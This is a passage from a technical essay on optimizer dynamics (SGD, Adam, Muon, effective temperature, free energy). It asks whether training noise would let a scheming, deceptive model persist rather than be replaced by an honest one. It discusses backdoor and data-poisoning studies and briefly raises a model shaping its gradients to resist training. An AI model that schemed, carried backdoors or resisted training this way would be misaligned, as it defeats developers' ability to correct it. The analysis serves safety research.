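Now suppose that only a fraction f of the tokens favors the better solution, with a slope of h on those tokens and zero on the rest. The average slope is fh. If every token contributes noise in that direction, the number of tokens needed is

N > σ²/(f²h²)

and a signal that is 100 times rarer takes 10,000 times as much data. But if the other tokens barely touch that direction, the noise becomes rarer along with the signal, and the condition is

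fN > σ²/h²

Only the number of relevant tokens then matters, regardless of how much other text surrounds them.

Data poisoning seems to be a case of the second kind. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing normal text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

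For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If learning the trick lowered the loss by one nat on each random token, the average loss would have fallen by only about 6 × 10⁻⁷ nats. If clean text had added noise in the relevant direction at a steady rate, 20 times as much clean text would have required about 4.5 times as many poisoned documents. Larger models may learn more from each document, which could mask some of this effect, but Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and saw little change.

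A model can learn from a tiny average loss gap if the gap is concentrated in a few places. In backdoor poisoning, each poisoned document produces a large gradient, and almost nothing else in the data involves the trigger. A speed penalty spread thinly over ordinary tokens has neither advantage. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that made a model switch to German, clean training slowly weakened the backdoor once the poisoned documents stopped, so even a strong signal needs some repetition to keep its effect.

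Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this fading for individual facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented people and places into the data, in one version ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The probability of the right answer jumped after each exposure and then sank. The fraction of the gain that survived fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Forgetting would be exponential if the loss had the same curvature in every direction, but many directions with different curvatures could together produce this slow decline, as could interference from other text.

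Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact if the gap between exposures exceeds some threshold, because each gain disappears before the next exposure. They predicted this threshold by extending fitted lines and did not observe it directly. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences, each exposure taught the model more, but the predicted threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter. A weak signal that appears in every batch has no such gaps, though it still competes with noise at every step.

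In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), 360-million-parameter models answered questions about invented facts more accurately the more often those facts had appeared. Accuracy rose rapidly up to about 300 exposures, with little further gain near 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets.

A model can fail to learn repeated facts because of limited capacity rather than gradient noise. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb steadily. Their explanation is that a small model lowers its total loss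 more by using its limited storage for web text. Larger models learned the biographies at lower proportions. A failure to learn something therefore doesn't prove that its gradient was lost in noise, because the best model of that size might not have learned it either.

### Faint signals in every batch

"Subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it, is a closer analogue to a thinly spread speed penalty. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network to classify handwritten digits. They then used only images of random noise to train a student with the same initial weights to copy three extra outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits. The student still classified real digits with 55 percent accuracy on average, compared with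 10 percent for guessing.

Across 100 seeds, the student's gradient pointed very slightly toward better digit classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A component of that size accounts for about one part in 18,000 of the gradient's squared length. When Kitkana and Arora removed it wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still learned to copy the extra outputs as well as before. They used Adam, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same digit effect with plain SGD.

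This signal was small compared with the whole gradient, but not compared with the noise in its own direction. The alignment was positive on 78 percent of steps. If it was roughly normally distributed across steps, its mean was about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, and a few hundred steps were more than enough for the signal to add up. In the earlier example with a loss gap of 10⁻⁶ nats, the mean is about 0.03 standard deviations per step, and the slope has to outweigh the noise over the course of a million steps.

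Subliminal learning can have large effects in language models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters named the cat as its favorite animal in 3 percent of answers before training and 91 percent afterwards, though its training data never mentioned animals. The data consisted of sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred cats, and sequences from an unbiased teacher had no such effect. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may have little bearing on pretraining.

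Watermarks can test whether a model learns a weak, consistent signal from ordinary-looking text. A watermark slightly biases a model's choice of words so that a statistical test can later identify its output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports traces of a watermark in a model fine-tuned on data that was only 5 percent watermarked, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), models learned to produce watermarked text themselves. The watermarks that distorted the text least took many more samples to learn, and the models lost the ability after further training on normal text.

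## How Adam changes the effect of small gradients

The calculations so far apply to plain SGD. Most language-model developers instead use Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient according to that weight's recent gradients. A small gradient can then move a weight much faster, but the gradient is no larger relative to the noise than before.

### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of the batch gradient x and one of its square:

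m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)x

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)x²

Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them by dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then takes the step

parameter ← parameter − η m / (√v + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so m averages over roughly the last 10 steps and v over the last 1,000. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports that β₂ = 0.95 is more common in language modeling, where v therefore averages over about the last 20 steps.

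If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m and √v would both grow a thousandfold and Adam's step would stay the same. A small gradient is therefore a problem only if it is small relative to the noise.

Suppose a parameter has a true gradient g and batch noise σ/√B. Once the running averages settle, m is g on average and v is about g² + σ²/B, so

average step ≈ η g / √(g² + σ²/B)

When a parameter's gradient is much larger than the noise, Adam's step has size η. When noise dominates, the average step is about η g√B/σ, as Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) derive in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*. This step is proportional to the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio in one batch.

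Take two parameters with the same true gradient but very different noise:

| | Quiet parameter | Noisy parameter |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch noise | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| Average step, SGD | 0.000001η | 0.000001η |
| Average step, Adam | 0.1η | 0.0001η |
| Movement from slope ÷ movement from noise, after a million steps of either | 100 | 0.1 |

### Faster travel through the same noise

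The last row doesn't depend on the optimizer, because Adam divides the signal and the noise by the same number. Over n steps, the slope moves a parameter by about ηng√B/σ, while noise moves it by about η√n. The ratio is g√(nB)/σ, as for SGD, so the weakest slope that can outweigh the noise is still σ/√N. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two movements on a straight slope for RMSprop, which is Adam without gradient averaging.

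Adam can shorten the travel time. In the previous section's example (a loss gap of 10⁻⁶ nats over a distance of 1, σ = 0.1 and batches of 10⁷ tokens), SGD covered only a tenth of the distance in a million steps. If the whole slope lies along a single parameter, Adam with a learning rate of η = 0.001 takes an average step of 0.03η and covers the full distance in about 32,000 steps. The smallest gap that can be crossed in a million steps falls from 10⁻⁵ nats with SGD to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats with Adam. This is about equal to the limit set by noise, which Adam doesn't change, so travel time is no longer the tighter limit in this example.

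Weight decay can cancel much of this gain. At a common setting, it shrinks the weight by 0.1η times its value at each step. If the weight starts at 0 and the better solution is at 1, the weight stops growing at about 0.3, where the shrinkage balances the average push of 0.03η. Getting close to 1 would require a loss gap of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Weight decay helps if the better solution has the smaller weight.

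Curvature also limits Adam more than SGD, because Adam's larger steps erase old updates sooner. For this parameter, Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of about 30, so the direction counts as flat over a million steps only if its curvature is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁵ for SGD at a learning rate of 0.1.

### Batch size and the square-root rule

Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed to cover a given distance under Adam, but not under SGD. Quadrupling the batch size halves the gradient noise, which doubles Adam's average step as long as the noise is still much larger than the average gradient.

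Because of this, Adam's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, whereas SGD's should grow in proportion to it. With the amount of data fixed, a batch four times as large leaves a quarter as many steps. If Adam's learning rate doubles, the slope moves the parameters four times as far per step on average, so the total movement from the slope is unchanged. The total movement from noise is also unchanged. Malladi and colleagues proved that this square-root rule approximately preserves the course of training when noise dominates the gradient, provided that 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ grow in proportion to the batch size and ε shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root.

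In their large-scale experiments, small-batch and large-batch runs under the rule ended within 1.5 percent of each other in accuracy on images and within 0.5 in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on text. At a perplexity of 20, a difference of 0.5 would be 0.025 nats, so this agreement is weak evidence about gaps of a thousandth of a nat. Aach and colleagues also found cases where quadrupling the batch and doubling the learning rate gave nearly identical noise-scale curves, in language models and image generators. But *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that a scaling rule can mislead if its only justification is that it leaves an approximating equation unchanged.

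### Why Adam beats SGD on language

If SGD does worse on language because it moves slowly, removing the noise should not help it much. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, trained small transformers with increasingly large batches, up to the entire dataset. The gap between SGD and Adam didn't close, and on some tasks it widened. SGD's loss at each step was nearly the same for most batch sizes, while Adam needed fewer steps as batches grew.

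Rare words seem to account for much of SGD's disadvantage relative to Adam on language models. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 and tracked its loss separately for common and rare tokens. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, whereas Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. They reproduced the effect with images by adding about 10,000 classes of five examples each to a dataset of handwritten digits. Gradient descent hardly learned the new classes, even when each batch contained the whole dataset.

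Their explanation uses a toy loss in which each class has its own weight and contributes in proportion to its frequency π. The distance of a weight from its best value is multiplied by 1 − ηπ at each step, where η is the learning rate, so the weight for a class that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to get equally close. Raising the learning rate can't fix this, because the weights for common classes would become unstable. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its size, which cancels π.

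Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, split Adam's step into two factors. Ignoring ε,

m/√v = sign(m) / √(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

The sign gives the direction, and the denominator shortens the step when the estimated variance, v − m², is large relative to m². Even without the denominator, the average step depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is normally distributed, the quiet parameter's gradient has the right sign in about 54 percent of single batches, so moving by η in the direction of the sign gives an average step of 0.08η. The noisy parameter's gradient has the right sign in 50.004 percent of batches.

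In their experiments on three image tasks and one text task, the sign accounted for most of the difference between Adam and SGD with momentum. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) also treated the variance factor as secondary. Orvieto and Gower's much larger comparison, with over 1,300 language models, suggests that it matters more. At 160 million parameters, carefully tuned SGD reached a perplexity of 53.62, signed momentum (a step of η in the direction of m's sign) reached 23.23, and Adam reached 21.86. Signed momentum thus closed 96 percent of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam, but the remaining difference is still 0.06 nats of loss, and Adam matched signed momentum's result with three quarters of the training budget.

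However, Adam doesn't equalize travel across a whole network. In *MoLS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured signal-to-noise ratios in language models of 60 million to 7 billion parameters. They estimated that, compared with the attention layers' value and output matrices, the typical ratio was 8 to 13 times lower in the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and 4 to 10 times lower in the output head, which turns the final layer into token predictions. When they raised the learning rates of these parts to compensate, the final perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 14.51 to 13.45, a 0.08-nat drop in loss. A higher learning rate amplifies signal and noise equally, so the improvement suggests that slow travel had noticeably raised these models' loss.

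### Very small gradients, rare bursts and spread-out signals

The constant ε limits how much Adam can enlarge small gradients. With a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ and batch noise of 10⁻⁹, the average step would be 0.1η without ε but is only about 0.009η with ε = 10⁻⁸. When batch gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η/ε. Perhaps few parameters have batch gradients that small. If a batch gradient has a length of 0.2 spread evenly over 100 billion parameters, each parameter's gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, well above ε. Orvieto and Gower found that even an extremely small ε worked well in their models.

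Some parameters get no gradient for long stretches and then a sudden burst x. The burst raises m to (1 − β₁)x and v to (1 − β₂)x², so the next step has length η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), whatever the size of x. With Kingma and Ba's settings, that step is 3.2η, and the parameter moves about 32η in total before m fades. With β₂ = 0.95, the total is about 6η. Under SGD, a burst of 10⁻⁴ moves the parameter by only 10⁻⁴η. Adam therefore lets a small, isolated gradient move a parameter much further than SGD would, but it moves the parameter just as far when that gradient points in the wrong direction.

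For signals that recur more often, rarity slows learning less under Adam than under SGD. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta studied a simple model that predicts each token from the previous one, using a vocabulary of V tokens. When each token has only a few possible successors, a parameter gets a useful gradient from about one example in V. This divides the average gradient by V but the noise only by √V. The number of steps needed to learn is therefore proportional to √V under Adam, up to a logarithmic factor, and to V under SGD. A signal that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to move a parameter under SGD but only 10 times as long under Adam. Their experiments with this model matched the prediction for Adam.

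Many useful changes involve more than one parameter. If a slope is spread evenly over k parameters with equal, independent noise, each parameter's gradient is smaller by a factor of √k, but so is the distance it has to move, so the time needed stays the same. Correlated noise can slow Adam down. Suppose the loss falls when two parameters rise together, with a slope of 10⁻⁶ along that direction. Each parameter's gradient has batch noise of about 10⁻², but the two errors are nearly opposite, so they mostly cancel along the shared direction and leave noise of only 10⁻⁵, the same as for the quiet parameter in the table. Adam still divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's own noise of 10⁻², so it moves along the shared direction at 0.0001η per step, instead of the 0.1η it would reach if it divided by the noise along that direction.

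Adam can also stop the errors in the two parameters from cancelling. This happens if the better solution requires the parameters to move in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 and the noise is again almost entirely at right angles to that direction, because Adam rescales the two errors by different amounts. In a flat landscape, the direction's signal-to-noise ratio per step drops from 0.1 with SGD to less than 0.001 with Adam, even though rescaling a single parameter leaves its ratio unchanged. Balles and Hennig's analysis centers on a related weakness of the sign update, which works best when the directions of high and low curvature line up with individual parameters.

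### Muon and variance-aware variants

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradient as Adam does, then adjusts the averaged matrix so that all its singular values (its strengths along its principal directions) are about equal. Li, Fan and Li (2026) describe this in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* as the matrix version of taking a sign. A weak principal direction in the averaged gradient gets about as long a step as a strong one, whether it contains signal or noise. Orvieto and Gower point out that recent large-scale versions of Muon still use Adam for embeddings, output heads and normalization parameters.

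Muon doesn't track how noisy each entry of the gradient is. Li and colleagues modified it to divide each entry of the averaged gradient by its estimated noise before equalizing the singular values. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model reached standard Muon's final loss in about three quarters of the steps.

The difference could be large for a single parameter with little gradient noise in an otherwise noisy matrix. Standard Muon doesn't scale that parameter individually, so the parameter would probably lose most of the speed that Adam gives it. Dividing by the noise first should restore some of that speed. Li and colleagues measured overall loss and speed, so their results don't test this directly.

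### Whether Adam would expose a small inefficiency

Adam can turn a gradient of 10⁻⁶ into a tenth of a full step in parameters with little other gradient noise. It could therefore make training sensitive to tiny inefficiencies, including a schemer's extra reasoning, but only if their gradients are in such parameters.

A self-contained circuit whose only effect was to disturb the model's predictions very slightly would have small gradients, but their variation from batch to batch might also be small. Adam could then remove the circuit about as quickly as one that did a thousand times more harm.

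The speed penalty probably doesn't produce a gradient like this. It comes mainly from capacity lost to the extra reasoning, so much of the gradient toward a better model would fall on weights that also do other work. Those weights get gradients from all kinds of text, and the noise in those gradients would swamp the faint signal from wasted capacity. Errors on the task would also add noise to the gradients of the weights behind the scheming, because the schemer's good behavior depends on those weights. Reaching the better model would mean changing many of these weights together, and Adam can't isolate a low-noise direction that spans noisy parameters.

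Wen and colleagues' measurements can't rule out the favorable case, because they are averages over whole weight matrices and could hide a small group of parameters with little gradient noise. To tell whether Adam's advantage applies to scheming, we would need to know which weights produce the extra reasoning and how noisy their gradients are.

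## Effective temperature and the preference among nearly equal solutions

At a constant learning rate, SGD eventually stops making progress, and the weights keep wandering in a region where the pull of the slope balances the scatter from gradient noise. If two nearly equal solutions are both within reach, the strength of this wandering affects how much time the weights spend near each. Researchers call this strength an effective temperature, by analogy with physics, where hotter particles climb farther up the sides of a valley.

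### Temperature in a quadratic bowl

Suppose that the loss rises from its minimum as ½λw², where w is a weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. Each SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ and adds a random error with variance η²σ²/B. The variance V of w settles where the shrinking removes as much as the noise adds:

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²/B

When ηλ is small, this gives V = T/λ, where

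T = ησ²/(2B)

is the effective temperature, in nats. On average, noise then raises the loss by ½λV, which is T/2 whatever the curvature. A weight scatters widely in a flat direction and narrowly in a steep one, but the extra loss is the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, point out that this matches a law of physics called equipartition. They show that curvature also cancels for sign descent, a simple relative of Adam, though the formula for the extra loss is different.

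Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treated a bowl with many dimensions. They assumed a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise with the same covariance everywhere, and steps small enough to approximate as continuous motion. The covariance matrix V of the weights then satisfies

VH + HV = (η/B)Σ

where H is the Hessian and Σ the gradient covariance, as before. If the noise is equal in all directions, V is T times the inverse of H, which is the one-dimensional result in every direction at once. Mandt and colleagues caution that their assumptions often fail early in training, before the weights have found a bowl to settle in.

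### The odds between two solutions

If the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, the long-run distribution has a simple form even when the loss has many bowls. The probability density at weights θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), which physicists call the Gibbs distribution. Adding up the density around each of two solutions gives

odds of worse to better = exp(−Δ/T) × (volume of worse) / (volume of better)

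A solution's volume is roughly the amount of weight space around it that noise can easily reach. In a bowl-shaped minimum, the width in each direction is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. If the worse solution has a quarter of the curvature in one direction, its odds therefore double.

With equal volumes, a loss gap of T makes the better solution 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, and a gap of 10T makes it 22,000 times as likely. In the toy case with solutions A and B, T was five times the gap at the highest learning rate, which is why B barely came out ahead. (Population geneticists use a similar formula for weak selection.)

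The T given here follows from the equation of motion in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* and from the result that Azizian and colleagues derive for Gaussian noise, although the formula in *Three Factors* implies a temperature four times as high. The experiments in *Three Factors* support the dependence on η/B. Multiplying the learning rate and batch size of an image classifier by the same factor left the learning curve almost unchanged, and networks trained with a higher ratio ended in flatter regions.

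### Free energy and entropic forces

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns volume into a correction to the loss. SGD then favors the solution with the lower free energy,

F = average loss − T × entropy

where entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how widely the weights spread. For a bowl with N directions, leaving out terms that are the same for both solutions,

F = lowest loss + (T/2) × (ln λ₁ + … + ln λ_N)

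A solution with a slightly higher loss can therefore win if it is flatter in enough directions.

This preference for flatness doesn't require the weights to jump between separate solutions. Liu and colleagues picture a language model's loss as a river valley. The loss falls gently along the river, at position y, and rises steeply on either side as ½a(y)x². Noise keeps x bouncing between the walls with an average square of T/a(y). If the valley narrows downstream, the same bounce raises the loss more there, so the average gradient pushes the weights back upstream with a force of

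(T/2) × (rate at which ln a(y) increases)

This is an entropic force. If the valley narrows quickly enough, the force cancels the downward slope of the valley floor and the weights never reach the lower loss. So even when a smooth path leads from a schemer to a better model, SGD follows it only if the loss falls faster than the curvature term rises.

### Why the total noise misleads

Suppose, for illustration, that gradient noise raises a model's loss by 0.05 nats, spread evenly over 10⁹ directions. The noise adds the same T/2 per direction to the loss at each of two solutions, and most of the increase doesn't affect the choice between them. Setting 10⁹ × T/2 equal to 0.05 gives T = 10⁻¹⁰ nats. A loss gap of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats between the solutions is more than a thousand times smaller than the total increase, but 400,000 times larger than T. If the two solutions had equal volumes, the worse one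 would have essentially no chance of being chosen.

However, the volumes are unlikely to be equal. If the better solution has 10 percent more curvature in n directions, its free energy rises by (T/2) × n × ln 1.1. This increase cancels the gap when n is about 8 million, which is less than 1 percent of the directions.

Liu and colleagues' experiments provide a measured value to replace the 0.05. They trained GPT-2-small on web text with Adam, mostly at a learning rate of 0.0006, then changed the rate to various final values over the last 1,000 steps. Except at low final rates, the final loss was close to 3.145 nats plus 110 times the final learning rate, so noise adds about 0.066 nats at a rate of 0.0006. From the measured gradient noise, they estimated that this added loss is spread across about 5 million directions, equal to 4 percent of the model's parameter count.

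| | Illustration | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added by noise | 0.05 nats | 0.066 nats |
| Directions sharing it | 1 billion | 5 million |
| Effective temperature T | 10⁻¹⁰ nats | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats |
| Gap of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, divided by T | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| Directions with 10% more curvature that cancel the gap | 8 million | 32,000 |
| The same as a share of all directions | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The 5 million is much less certain than the 0.066 nats, because it relies on the formula for sign descent without momentum and on equal noise in every direction. Fortunately it hardly matters. The number of directions cancels out of the curvature term, which is simply

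(loss added by noise) × (average difference in ln λ)

For GPT-2-small, an average curvature difference of 0.06 percent would cancel a loss gap of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which shrinks both the curvature term and the effective temperature T.

Nobody knows how much a schemer and a comparable honest model differ in curvature on average, or even which has more. A schemer's extra reasoning might require more of the weights to have precise values, which would put it in a sharper minimum and add to its disadvantage. Or its simpler goal might leave more weights free to vary, in which case the curvature term would favor it.

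Liu and colleagues also tested directly for entropic forces. They trained at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ended every run at 0.0006, and compared the losses at equal values of the learning rate summed over all steps. Without entropic forces, runs with equal sums should have traveled equally far down the river. The curves nearly coincided, though lower rates gave slightly lower losses, as expected if the valley narrows a little downstream. The runs were short, and a shift of 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats would be too small to see on such curves.

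### Noise that differs between directions

Real gradient noise differs greatly between directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured it in small image classifiers and found that the noise covariance had a rank of only 0.3 to 2 percent of the number of weights, so there was almost no noise in nearly all directions. They proved, under some assumptions about the long-run distribution, that SGD still minimizes a kind of free energy, but with the loss replaced by a different function, which they call a potential. The potential is the same as the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions.

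SGD can have a strong preference between two solutions with equal loss. Suppose that, in one dimension, two such solutions have equal curvature and lie on either side of a ridge. On the left, the ridge's height is 10 times the effective temperature T. On the right, the gradient variance is twice as large, which doubles the temperature, so the same height is only 5 times the temperature. The weights therefore escape from the right far more easily, and in the long run they spend about 200 times as long on the left.

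Temperature can also differ between directions. In the small language models that Ignashin and colleagues studied, gradient variance was roughly proportional to curvature, so flat directions had much lower temperatures than sharp ones. If the path from a schemer to a better model runs along a flat direction, the average T in the table overstates the random motion along it, and travel time is more likely to be the limit. The entropic force from the sharp directions would still act on the path. When noise is proportional to curvature, this force depends on changes in the curvature itself rather than in its logarithm.

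Chaudhari and Soatto also predicted that unequal noise makes the weights circulate in closed loops, whereas in the Gibbs picture they wander with no preferred direction. To test this, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded the weights after each pass. They found slow oscillations and correlations that lasted much longer than they would expect from Brownian motion. These results are consistent with circulation, but slow movement along nearly flat directions could produce a similar pattern.

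Other tests of the simple picture have had mixed results. Luo and Wang (2020) report in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* that the relationships in *Three Factors* may not hold beyond the special case it studies, because curvature and gradient covariance matter separately. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence from two large image classifiers that the noise and loss often violate the assumptions behind the quadratic-bowl model.

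Azizian and colleagues proved, without most of these assumptions, that the long-run probability of a solution is approximately proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the noise-dependent energy mentioned earlier. For equal Gaussian noise, E is 2L/σ², which gives the same exponent as the Gibbs formula. But the theorem holds in the limit of a very low learning rate, and it doesn't determine the effect of volume. With millions of directions, a curvature term that vanishes in this limit can still outweigh a tiny loss gap at realistic learning rates.

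### Experiments on free energy

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested whether free energy describes real networks. They trained image classifiers for 1.6 million steps at many fixed learning rates. For each rate, they measured the average loss, estimated the entropy from 1,000 successive weight settings, and looked for a temperature at which that rate had the lowest free energy.

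In a small network that couldn't fit all of its training images, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. A larger network could fit every image, and its temperature fell toward zero at low learning rates. As a network approaches a perfect fit to every example, the gradient for each example shrinks to zero, and so does the noise. SGD can then minimize the training loss directly. Pretraining on a vast amount of text is more like the first case, but fine-tuning on a small dataset could be like the second, where temperature would not permanently limit the loss differences SGD can resolve.

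The researchers chose each temperature to minimize the free energy, so their finding is that a steadily rising temperature was possible. They didn't measure how often SGD ends at one of two competing solutions rather than the other.

In a more demanding test, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, used a physical analogy to predict how entropy should respond to changes in the learning rate and weight decay. In an image classifier with about 44,000 weights, the smoothed measurements matched the prediction to within about 3 percent. But their theory, like Chaudhari and Soatto's, replaces the loss with an unknown potential. It also treats the average gradient variance as constant, although the variance changed with the training settings. These results support using a temperature to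 describe SGD, but they don't establish that odds of exp(−Δ/T) apply to a real loss gap.

### Drift toward quiet regions

Gradient noise that varies across parameter space may by itself bias SGD toward some solutions. *SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021) compares SGD to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. The grain moves faster in the warm water, so it spends more time in the cold water. By the same reasoning, SGD should drift toward regions where the gradient varies less between examples, and the drift should be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

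Byrnes objected that particles don't always accumulate where they move more slowly. Air molecules are slow to leave the gaps in a pile of rocks, but they are also slow to enter, and at a uniform temperature the air is equally dense inside and outside. He wondered whether it matters if the size of a random step depends on where the step starts or where it ends.

johnswentworth replied with a random walk along a line of states, in which the walker leaves each state at that state's own rate and is equally likely to go either way. The long-run probability of a state is then inversely proportional to its leaving rate, so the walker does collect in the slow states. Byrnes answered, "That makes sense." SGD resembles this walk, because it computes each noisy gradient at the point it is about to leave. The average step is still exactly the learning rate times the true downhill slope, so no single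 step leans toward the quiet region.

This effect is weak on a flat stretch of loss. If one part of the stretch has 10 percent less gradient variance, the weights spend about 10 percent more time there, as they would with a loss gap of a tenth of T. The effect becomes strong when the weights have to climb, as in the ridge example. johnswentworth had little evidence about which models the bias favors but suspected that it favors modular ones. A commenter raised a possibility closer to scheming, that SGD might reward a model that managed to make its gradient nearly the same on every example, perhaps to resist training.

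Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, arrive at a similar preference from the finite length of SGD's steps. They show that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like smooth descent on a modified loss, which adds

(η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

The part of this term that comes from noise equals T/2 summed over all directions. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives an expression of the same form from entropy production, a measure of how irreversible a process is.

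Solutions with low gradient noise are not necessarily flat, though. Ziyin and colleagues found that two-layer linear networks move to sharper solutions when some outputs have much noisier targets than others, and to the flattest ones when the noise is balanced. They conclude that SGD has "no inherent preference for flatter minima", and suggest that noise in language is probably imbalanced because some words are far more predictable than others. Their theory relies on exact symmetries in the network, so it is unclear how it applies to a path away from scheming. But it is a reason not to assume that noise always favors the flatter of two solutions.

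### Too little time to reach equilibrium

The Gibbs odds describe where SGD ends up after unlimited time. In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025), the average number of steps needed to reach the best solution grows as exp(E/η), where E depends on the noise and on the barriers between solutions. The worst trap SGD is liable to fall into largely determines this time, even if an easier route exists. The growth closely matched the theory in a test with two weights, three minima and 500 runs at each learning rate.

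Even without barriers, a model can be slow to settle, because the weights need about 1/(ηλ) steps to settle along a direction of curvature λ. In the free-energy experiments on small image classifiers, the runs with the lowest learning rates had not settled after 1.6 million steps, and Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 runs lasted only 10,000 steps. In a language model, the Gibbs odds are therefore more plausible for nearby solutions in one valley than for solutions in separate valleys. Entropic forces require less settling, because only the sharp directions have to settle while the weights move slowly along the flat ones.

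### Degenerate solutions

The formula for volume fails when the curvature λ in some direction is zero, because 1/√λ is then infinite. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures the volume of these degenerate solutions with a learning coefficient ℓ. The volume of weight space where the loss is within a small ε of its minimum is roughly proportional to ε^ℓ, so a lower ℓ means a broader solution. With one weight, ℓ is 1/2 if the loss rises as w² and 1/4 if it rises as w⁴. A quadratic bowl with d directions has ℓ = d/2.

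A Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability in proportion to its prior probability and how well it predicts the data. After n independent examples, the worse of two solutions has the higher total probability if

(ℓ of better − ℓ of worse) × ln n > nΔ

Because nΔ grows much faster than ln n, the better solution is always preferred with enough data. For Δ = 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats and 10¹³ tokens, nΔ is 4 × 10⁸ and ln n is about 30. For the worse solution to be preferred, its coefficient would have to be about 13 million lower, and in a model with a billion parameters the coefficient can't exceed 500 million. With 10⁸ tokens of fine-tuning data, a difference of about 220 would be enough.

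A Bayesian learner trained on n tokens has an effective temperature of 1/n. The estimated T for GPT-2-small corresponds to an n of about 38 million, but the model was trained on 4.9 billion tokens. If the Gibbs picture applied, SGD at the full learning rate would therefore give volume much more weight, relative to loss, than a Bayesian learner with the same data.

SGD can also fail to reach the solution that a Bayesian learner would favor. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares the two on toy losses with one or two weights. SGD readily escaped from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one, in line with the Bayesian prediction. But when both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one.

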